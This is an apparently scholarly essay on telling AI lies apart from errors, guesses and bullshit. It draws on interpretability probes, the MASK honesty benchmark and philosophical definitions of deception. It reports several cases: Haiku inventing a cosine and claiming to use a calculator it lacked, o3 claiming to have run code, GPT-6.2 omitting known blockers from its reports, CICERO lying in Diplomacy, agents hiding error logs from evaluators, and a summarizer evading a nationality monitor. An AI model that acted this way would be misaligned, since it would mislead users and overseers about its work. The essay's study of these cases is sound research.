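The scores can come from outside or inside the model. The outside scores use only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability that it produces the answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, called P(True). The inside score comes from a probe, which reads the model's activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

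One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma usually answered "BMW":

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
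| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Across the three models, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best outside score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked a correct answer first even though the model never gave one.

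This is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while containing information that points to the right one, but it is weaker evidence that the model believes the right answer. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465, which means it did not rate the answer as more likely right than wrong. The probe also read the model's activations after the researchers had supplied the answer, and a model may recognize an answer that it can't recall unaided. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The experiment gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, so their wrong answers look like failures of recall.

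The experiment also suggests how many errors hidden knowledge could explain. When the models picked the likeliest word at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the list raised it to 32.0%. So even with the reference answer on the list, the probe would have reduced the number of errors by only about a seventh. A better probe might find more hidden knowledge, and larger models might have more or less of it. But for most of the wrong answers to these questions, the experiment found no sign that the model could have done better.

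### Signals of not knowing

A model that lacks an answer can still contain information that the answer is missing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", components that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how the features influence one another and the output. Because the approximation is imperfect, they also strengthened or weakened the features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

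Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A trace of the model's computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which made "Austin" a more likely output. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features meet one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, because changing them changes what the model does.

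Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on a question about an invented name, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. The trace pointed to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

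When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features while asking about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". So Haiku has internal states that help determine whether it admits ignorance, and these are partly separate from its knowledge of the fact.

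A model's internal states can wrongly indicate that it knows an answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Some of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The model had apparently treated recognizing Karpathy's name as a sign that it knew his papers.

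The Karpathy answer is therefore a poor example of a model knowingly guessing. Haiku's signal that it didn't know the answer was too weak, so it was wrong about its own knowledge as well as about the paper. A developer would have to fix this kind of error differently, because asking a model to report its doubts doesn't help if it hasn't registered any.

The account of how Haiku declines to answer also has gaps. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions worked only at strengths well beyond the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples in the paper come from these successes.

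Other evidence suggests that models have some information about their own ignorance on a wider range of questions. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering, the chance that they knew the answer. The estimates were informative and rose when the prompt included relevant source material, but they were less reliable on new kinds of task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right. The match was much worse after the later stages of training, which included RLHF. Training may have damaged the model's information about its own ignorance, or the answer probabilities may only have stopped reflecting that information.

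A model can also have this information without using it. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested kept guessing even when the instructions stated a penalty for errors.

### A result with no trace of a calculation

The clearest candidate for a made-up answer is Haiku's response to an arithmetic problem. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. With the angle in radians, one can subtract 3,727 full turns, which leaves about 5.57 radians, and take the cosine of that, about 0.755. Haiku can't do this directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and stated a result.

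The researchers traced how Haiku arrived at its cosine answer and found no sign of a real calculation. They describe the answer as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. For comparison, they traced a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the features showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, as its written working implied.

The researchers then told Haiku that the user had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and this time Haiku worked backwards. It divided 4 by 5, presented 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplied by 5 to reach the user's answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's working led to those instead. On the square root problem, it got the correct result whatever the user suggested.

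The trace could have missed a calculation, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Haiku could also have made a better guess than a random number between −1 and 1. About 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values cover only a tenth of the range. A model that had learned this pattern could improve its guesses by choosing numbers near −1 or 1, but it would still not know the cosine of this particular angle.

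The cosine example is stronger evidence that Haiku lacked the answer than that it lacked the information that it was guessing. Lindsey and colleagues looked for a calculation, and they do not report whether anything like the "can't answer" features was active when Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator. If it was, the answer would be a known guess. The claim about the calculator should also be judged separately from the number, because a model that lacks the cosine could still have the information that it has no calculator.

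Another of their examples shows that a model can produce text without first representing what the text means. They asked Haiku to join the first letters of four words and explain how to make the thing the letters spelled. Haiku wrote the right word, but the trace suggested that it had worked out each letter separately and never combined them internally, so it seems to have had no representation of the word until it had written it. A correct output can therefore also give a false impression of what the model had worked out beforehand.

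### Asking the same question many times

Few developers can trace every answer in this way, and users of commercial models can't see the models' internals. The easiest alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree.

Simple matching would count "10 September" and "September 10th" as different answers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues solved this problem with semantic entropy, which they presented in *Nature* in 2024. It groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures how spread out the groups are:

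H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a stranger's birthday. If all ten name the same date, the entropy is 0. If they split five and five between two dates, it is 1 bit, and if they split four, three and three between three dates, it is about 1.57 bits. High entropy is a sign that the model is making up the date as it goes along.

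This test does not catch consistent errors. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, and Farquhar and colleagues meant their method only for arbitrary errors. A model can also answer consistently out of habit, without any belief about which answer is right. In the rerun of Wen and colleagues' training, the policy that chose the same letter for almost every question would probably have chosen it again if the researchers had repeated a question. Training that rewards one kind of reply can therefore make guesses more consistent.

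Low entropy does not rule out hidden knowledge either. Gemma answered the Volvo question with "BMW" about three times in four, even though its activations favored the correct answer.

High entropy in a model's answers can mean either that the model knows it is guessing or that it has no settled belief. Asking it for a probability in several wordings can distinguish the two cases, for example when the question is how many stars are in the Milky Way.

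### Changing the incentive or the evidence

If a model states something false because of a reward or an instruction, it may answer differently once the reward or instruction is gone. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave it prompts that pressured it to state something false. Then they sent a follow-up designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of the role it had been playing, and asked whether its previous reply had been honest. Its answers matched the researchers' labels of honest and dishonest replies in 83.6% of cases.

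That is useful evidence that many of the false replies were not simple mistakes. But a model trained to please users may confess because the follow-up question sounds like an accusation, much as the assistant in DeVilling's example apologized for inventing the time in Tokyo. Removing an instruction from a prompt is also much easier than removing the effects of training. If RLHF has taught a model to vouch for its code whenever asked, a neutral question will get the same assurance.

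Researchers can supply missing evidence to test whether it changes a model's answer. Suppose a model claims that a microwave oven has a quick-start button when the product record doesn't say whether it has one. Researchers can add an entry stating that there is no button and ask again. If the model drops the claim, it can use the information, so the lack of that information probably caused the original claim. If the model repeats the claim, something else is causing it.

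A model might also drop a claim just because someone challenged it, so a good version of the test would include two controls: an entry confirming the button and one about something irrelevant, such as the color of the door. A model that retracts the claim in all three cases is responding to the challenge rather than the evidence. The test can't show what the model believed at the start, because the new evidence may replace that belief. Ren and colleagues kept prompts such as "new evidence suggests" out of their benchmark for this reason.

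Asking a model to check its own answer can reveal information it did not use when answering. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, P(True) ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did, for every model and type of question. The models could verify some answers they were unlikely to generate. But a model can also rate its own mistake as correct for the same reason it made the mistake. On the Volvo question, P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980, and "BMW" was close behind.

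Whether a model passes the check is also weak evidence of what it knew earlier. If a model finds a bug when asked to review its code, it may have discovered the bug only during the review.

### What MASK does when a model has no stable belief

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) combines several of these tests. It measures honesty (whether a model's statements match its beliefs) separately from accuracy (whether its beliefs match the facts). Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

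Each example works as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement, for instance a request to write publicity material for which the truth is inconvenient.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, if any.
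4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers.

The benchmark records a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and the statement contradicts them. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, or show that the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief" and does not count the statement as a lie. It treats evasive replies the same way. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

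In the paper's main comparison of ten models, the share of examples recorded as lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These were the leading models of early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The result shows that models often contradict beliefs they express consistently elsewhere, at least when a prompt pushes them to.

The "no belief" category is a sensible safeguard because it stops the benchmark from treating every false statement as a lie. However, the main honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples recorded as lies, so a model with no stable beliefs would get a perfect score. This could distort comparisons between small and large models, because Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. It may explain part of their finding that models trained with more computation tended to score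 lower on honesty (a rank correlation of −0.60). Their other version of the score leaves out examples without a consistent belief, which makes the comparison fairer.

A model can also give consistent neutral answers by guessing. If it answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin, all five answers would agree about 6% of the time. If it gave one answer 90% of the time, all five would agree about 59% of the time. When the answers agree, the benchmark records a belief, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence, so it can't distinguish a firmly held error from a biased guess that the model recognizes as a guess.

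MASK detects lies by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers. Training on approval could remove the difference between them by making the model equally reassuring in both cases. MASK would then record a false answer as an honest mistake, even if the model knew it was false. This doesn't weaken the evidence for the lies MASK does record, but it means that a low rate of recorded lies is weak evidence that a model's other false statements are sincere.

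### Testing the routing program

Suppose an engineer at the delivery company wants to find out why the model said its routing program is correct. She could ask the model in several wordings whether the program always finds the shortest route, without mentioning a reviewer or a rating. She could describe a map on which the direct road is 10 km long and a winding route is 8 km, and ask which route the program will return. Suppose the program returns the direct road, because it stops the first time it reaches the destination. She could also ask for the probability that the program passes a test on a city map.

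If the tests worked perfectly, the four possibilities would give different results:

| | Neutral questions | Predicted route | Probability of passing |
|--|--|--|--|
| Lie | The program has a fault | 10 km | Low in every wording |
| Error | The program works | 8 km | High in every wording |
| Known guess | It may or may not work | Either | Middling in every wording |
| No settled belief | Depends on the wording | Either | Changes with the wording |

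Real results would probably be messier. The model might answer that the program works on every map but also predict that it will return the 10 km road. One explanation is that the first answer is a lie, and the engineer got past it by asking about a particular case. Another is that the model can follow the code step by step but has never connected the result with its general claim.

Asking about the map can also give the model the knowledge that the question is meant to detect, because the model may trace the code in its written reasoning to predict the route and discover the fault as it does so. The engineer could ask for an immediate answer without reasoning, then for another with reasoning. If only the second is right, the model was able to find the fault but probably had not done so when it wrote the assurance.

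Next, she could paste in the record of a city run in which the program returned a route that was too long and, in a separate conversation, the record of a successful run. If the model withdraws its assurance only after seeing the failed run, it is responding to the evidence. The company would then know that running the program on a city map before asking for a verdict should improve the verdict, though it still would not know whether the original assurance was a guess or an error.

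None of these tests is decisive alone, and several work only if the model cooperates. Probes for detecting lying from a model's activations could help, although they work less well when the model has no belief about the answer. The engineer's job would be easier if the model had run the program on a city map itself and its log showed the failure.

### Agents that misreport their own work

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, often make claims about what they have just done. When such a claim is false, the record of the agent's actions provides evidence about whether it knew the truth, which is missing when a model gets a stranger's birthday wrong.

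In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. o3 gave a number that was not prime and described the program it had supposedly used to test it. When the user pointed out the mistake, o3 attributed it to a copying error.

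The claims about the number and the program differ in what o3 could have known. It is hard to tell whether a number that long is prime without running code, so o3 may not have known whether this one was. But o3 could tell from its own conversation that it had not run a program, because the conversation contained no tool and no tool output. That makes its claim to have run one look more like a lie, or at least like a statement made without consulting available information.

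The later excuses are harder to classify. OpenAI's reasoning models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the system removes it after each turn. When the user asked o3 how it had found the number, o3 no longer had access to the reasoning behind its answer. Transluce suggested this as one possible cause of the invented explanations. In that case, o3 would have made up a plausible account because it had no record of its earlier reasoning.

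When investigators can read a model's reasoning, it sometimes settles the matter. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller model, for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it follow the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when such requests are too hard for the model, its reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception. They add that in models without such reasoning, the same false claim could come from deliberate deception, fabrication or a wish to please the user. But written reasoning is not a complete record, as Haiku's imaginary calculator shows.

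Some of o3's false claims may simply be wrong guesses. In its system card for o3, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI noted that o3 tended to make more claims overall than its predecessor o1 on a test of facts about people, which led to both more accurate claims and more fabricated ones. A model that answers more often will guess wrong more often, even if it is no more willing to state what it represents as false.

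A more recent case leaves less doubt about what information the model had. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", and its overview describes the obstacles as "known" (summarized in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

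When an agent tries to open a missing file, it normally gets an error message, which becomes part of the text it works from. The agent then has the relevant fact available, so no one has to find out whether it learned that fact in training or could recall it. The same holds for one group of MASK examples, which give the model the truth in private instructions and encourage it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples need no questions about belief because the prompt already contains the facts.

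The MASK benchmark counts only false statements, so it would still miss an agent that didn't mention the file in its report. An omission also doesn't prove that the agent meant to hide anything. On a long task, the error message may be thousands of words back, and the agent may not have used it when writing the report.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Adding instructions also tests whether the agent knew what it had left out. A general instruction to report obstacles does not name the missing file, so an agent that then reports the right file must have got the name from its own work.

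## Definitions of deception applied to a speaker without a belief

An agent that leaves a missing file out of its report has the error message in the text it works from, but a model that vouches for its routing program may have no view about city maps. Suppose the engineer's tests suggest that it has none, and that the program does fail in cities. The model told the reviewer that the program was correct, and she believed it and approved the program. Whether this counts as lying or deception depends on which of the definitions proposed by philosophers and AI researchers is used.

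### Lying and deceiving without knowing the truth

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating to another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The model did not believe that its assurance was false, so it did not lie. It also did not deceive the reviewer in the traditional sense, which requires intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

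Several philosophers find these definitions too narrow. Thomas Carson argues that a speaker can lie without believing her statement is false, as long as she does not believe it is true. Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no view about it. On either view, the assurance is a lie if the model can make statements. On a widely accepted account by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, a speaker making a statement must have a belief about what the words standardly mean and intend the listener to recognize that meaning. A model might have a belief about what "correct" means without having any belief about the program.

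Carson also widens the definition of deception, so that a person deceives someone by intentionally causing her to believe something false that he does not himself believe to be true. In the usual example, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is actually dangerous. Mahon is not persuaded by the argument for changing the definition, but many people would say that Michael deceived Gertrude.

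Michael seems deceptive in this example because we imagine that he wanted Gertrude to believe him. If he had mumbled "it's safe" out of habit, we would more naturally call him careless. So if a speaker can deceive without believing that the claim is false, it matters much more whether the speaker intends the listener to accept it.

### Whether the model intends to win approval

Francis Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition for AI agents in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. An agent deceives a target about a claim if:

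- the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target has a false belief about the claim; and
- the agent does not believe the claim.

The agent does not have to believe that the claim is false, so a model with no belief can deceive.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behavior. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would be content with the other policy if the outcome were certain anyway.

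Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller, which is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees the move but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. Its best policy is to always defend, because the opponent attacks only when it retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating. If the opponent never attacked, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. So it defends to prevent an attack, and the opponent falsely believes that it is strong.

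The signaller can see its own strength, but it defends whether it is strong or weak. Because it would act the same way in either case, by this definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The definition therefore treats an agent that ignores what it has observed like one that has observed nothing. The two can't be distinguished in this game because it has only one decision. A language model makes many decisions, so asking it to predict the program's route on a particular map could reveal a belief that its assurance did not reflect.

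In the routing case, the reviewer has a false belief, since she approved the program and would have rejected it if she had seen it fail. By assumption, the model does not believe the program works. The remaining question is whether the model intended her approval, and there are two ways to apply the test.

One option is to apply the definition to the training process. If reviewers had approved every program, whether or not it came with an assurance, all outputs would have had the same score and training would not have changed their probabilities. So any assurances that training on approval added are there because they win approval.

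The definition can also be applied to the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The engineer could tell the model that the company will install the program whatever the model writes, and see whether it still gives the assurance. If it does, it was not giving the assurance to win approval, even though approval made the habit common. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of intention, since we don't say that people intend whatever their upbringing rewarded. By this test, the late version of o3 that changed its behavior to suit its grader might count as intending to win approval on some tasks, but a model that adds the same sentence to all its code would not.

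The definition is also hard to apply outside toy problems. Sahbane and colleagues' program detects deception by checking every possible setting of a game, which they warn could become intractable in larger, more realistic games.

### Definitions without belief or intention

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. They do not require the AI system to have beliefs or goals, because it is controversial whether today's systems have any. They argue that the important question for reducing risk is whether a system shows patterns of behavior that we would call deceptive in a human.

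A model would meet this definition if training on approval led it to vouch regularly for faulty programs and people regularly believed it. A single misleading assurance would not be enough. The repeated assurances would serve to gain approval, and the definition does not depend on what the model believes.

The definition may cover too much. Park and colleagues' examples include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because their training rewards imitating human text. Some of these models may have learned the misconception as a fact, like a child who heard it from her parents. Almost all AI systems are trained for something other than truth alone, so few of their systematic errors could count as honest under this definition.

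The definition also groups together cases that differ in the information the system had. Meta's CICERO played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. In one game it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. CICERO's own messages contained the plan that contradicted this promise. In another case, its servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie, but they give no evidence that CICERO had any information about the failure. It may just have produced the sort of excuse that human players give.

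Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, offer a definition of deception that developers can calculate. They study RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages so that the evaluator sees a clean log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of clean logs, training teaches the agent to hide the errors.

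Let G be the true value of an outcome, and G_obs the value the evaluator estimates from what she can see. The evaluator's mistakes can go in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation and its average apparent value are both higher. The definition does not refer to the policy's beliefs or intentions.

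The 200 routing programs from the earlier example illustrate this. A working program is worth 1 and a faulty one 0. The reviewers' approval counts as an estimate of 1, and their rejection as an estimate of 0. The model before training is the reference.

| | Before training | After training |
|--|--|--|
| True value (share that work) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Apparent value (share approved) | 0.55 | 0.775 |
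| Average overestimation (faulty but approved) | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average underestimation (working but rejected) | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Overestimation and apparent value both rise, so this is deceptive inflation. In each column, the apparent value minus the true value equals overestimation minus underestimation.

This equation explains the main theorem of Lang and colleagues. Suppose the policy that looks best to evaluators is not the best one, and the best one does not look best to them. Then the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so it must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Lowering underestimation can detract from the work itself, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification". Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, so the advisor is well informed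 but there is no time left to plan.

Their measure also works in a case where the false positive rate is misleading. In the earlier example, where training fixed only the obviously faulty programs, the false positive rate rose, but average overestimation fell from 0.20 to 0.17, so there was no deceptive inflation.

The theory assumes that the policy sees everything the evaluator cannot, as the agent in the example sees the error message it hides. The definition doesn't depend on this assumption, so it applies equally to a model with no belief about its program. However, it compares whole policies, so it cannot show whether a particular assurance was deceptive. It also requires someone to know the true values.

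### Is the gain from bullshit only incidental?

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, propose what they call a functional definition, which draws on research into animal signals. A sender's signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
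- The receiver's belief differs from the sender's own belief, whether or not the receiver's belief is false.

This definition does not attribute intentions to the sender, but it still depends on what the sender believes. If the model has no belief about the routing program, there is nothing to compare with the reviewer's belief. Chen and colleagues seem not to have wanted this result, because they compare the receiver's beliefs with the facts instead when they describe deception over a series of signals. Under that version, a model with no belief could deceive someone over a long conversation, but it is unclear whether it could do so with a single assurance.

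They discuss bullshit separately, in the sense used by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, which does not require an intention to mislead. They accept that some bullshit may meet their criteria for deception, but argue that any benefit from bullshit is incidental, while deception follows a learned or optimized pattern. They suggest three signs of such a pattern: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, it recurs and strengthens in similar contexts, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does.

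The claim that bullshit benefits its speaker only incidentally is plausible for a model that has learned only to predict text. Such a model may impress someone with a made-up reference, but its training did not reward it for doing so. The claim is less plausible for a model trained on approval, because that training optimizes for the benefit itself.

The earlier experiments fit all three signs reasonably well. RLHF makes high-scoring outputs more likely, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant made unsupported claims consistently across many scenarios, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model's training. The models probably had no right answer to hide when the shop's product information was missing and in most of the reading questions. Neither study's training was typical of commercial assistants.

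Chen and colleagues count made-up references that get positive feedback as "incidentally beneficial errors". If a company then trains the model on that feedback, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up ratings, the benefit is no longer incidental. Nor is the benefit incidental in the carefully crafted advertising that Frankfurt counted as bullshit.

A speaker's words can be optimized for their effect whether or not the speaker has a belief about the subject. A con artist has such a belief and chooses words for their effect. Training a chat assistant on approval can optimize its words in the same way without giving it a belief.

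### From stick insects to poker players

Smith and colleagues sort deception by how the deceiver produces it. They adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986:

- Passive deception: a stick insect looks like a twig and cannot stop doing so. Similarly, training can shape an image generator to produce pictures that another network mistakes for real ones.
- Conditioned deception: an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, because whining has worked before. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably belongs here too.
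- Tactical deception: a poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold.

One can tell a habit from a tactic by changing what the audience believes and watching whether the behavior changes. A dog that keeps whining at a clearly skeptical owner is probably acting out of habit.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI model is misleading on purpose. Smith and colleagues describe a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarize loan applications. A second copy of the model then accepted or rejected the applications. The rewards favored applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this to conceal the bias, or it might have learned a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities.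 Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

The levels concern how a deceiver responds to its audience, so a model with no belief about its routing program could be at any of them. It might attach the same assurance to everything, give one only when a user seems to want it, or give one because it expects the reviewer to test only small maps. If the engineer tells the model that the reviewer will test a city map this time and the assurance disappears, the model may have been relying on an easy test. It may also have taken the news as a hint that the program has a fault.

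Smith and colleagues study only tactical deception, which they also call strategic. They don't deny that the lower levels can do harm, but they argue that developers can handle these, including sycophancy, with existing tools, by measuring the behavior and adjusting the training. A model that deceives strategically might recognize the measurement and behave well until it is over, so developers have a greater need to detect this kind of deception from the model's internals.

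This is a good argument about sycophancy, which researchers can measure without knowing the right answer. They can ask the same question on behalf of two users with opposite opinions and see whether the answer changes. Convincing errors are harder to measure, because someone has to recognize them as errors. In the earlier example, half of the routing programs were faulty both before and after training. A developer relying on the reviewers would have recorded a failure rate of 45% before training and 22.5% afterwards. The recorded rate would have halved although the actual rate had not changed, and further training against the reviewers' rejections could make the remaining faults even harder to detect.

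Smith and colleagues could reply that developers don't have to rely on hurried reviewers. Wen and colleagues detected the effect because their questions had answer keys and their programming problems had full sets of tests. A developer can build similar tasks, measure convincing errors there and train against them. That works if the improvement carries over to tasks without an answer key, but this is hard to check because there is no key to reveal the errors. Experts with plenty of time can check a sample of answers for many tasks, though this is expensive. For other tasks, even experts may eventually be unable to judge the answers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) compares people judging a far more capable AI system to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

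### Standards that do not require a known falsehood

Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means saying only what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying only what is true. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because outsiders can check whether a statement is true without working out what it means for an AI system to believe something.

They also point out a loophole in requiring honesty. If a system must believe what it says, and a false statement earns a reward, the system has an incentive to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". A routing model that came to trust its program because of such an incentive would pass a test of honesty, but the company's customers would be no better off.

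Under a strict reading of Evans and colleagues' definition, a model that asserts something it does not believe is dishonest, even if it has no contrary belief. But a test that looks for contradictions between a model's assertions and its beliefs will miss this case. MASK, for example, would not count it as a lie.

No system can be right all the time, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary AI systems should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard depends on what other systems could have recognized, not on what the speaker believed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a made-up cosine, any system with a calculator could have caught the mistake. If current coding agents routinely find faults like the one in the routing program, vouching for the program was negligent. A wrong answer to a problem that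 no existing system could have checked would not be negligent, and the standard would become stricter as systems improved.

Evans and colleagues also define an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it true. This definition only partly fits the routing assurance, because the reviewers' ratings favor working programs to some extent, so training on them puts some pressure on the model to be right. The definition fits better if it applies only to what the reviewers never test.

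Any such standard requires someone to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that make these decisions and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest that the rules should target egregious falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. The routing program is an easy case because its output can be checked against a city map.

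In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) draw on Frankfurt to introduce the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident outputs that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They think subtle errors and oversimplifications are the greatest danger because experts can miss them too, and they expect the damage to science, education and public debate to build up over time.

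"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes placing that duty on the company that provides the model, so it does not matter whether the model has beliefs. The paper finds few explicit duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of these apply only to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. The most promising precedent it identifies is a German ruling that held Google liable for defamation caused by its autocomplete suggestions, without requiring proof that the autocomplete system believed anything.

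Wachter and colleagues describe language models as "incidental truth tellers", whose true statements are an accident of probability and human feedback. That goes too far, because large models have internal representations of truth and raters can spot some errors. Wachter and colleagues also write that language models have no internal conception of confidence, which conflicts with the "can't answer" features that Anthropic's researchers later found in Haiku. The proposed duty doesn't depend on either claim. A harder problem is measuring the harm, which they acknowledge is not easy to quantify.

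English fraud law has explicitly addressed speakers without beliefs since *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus stated that the company had the right to use steam power, but it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which the directors took for granted and the Board largely refused. After the company failed, Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as one way of lacking belief. The directors won because they had honestly believed what they wrote, even if their grounds were poor.

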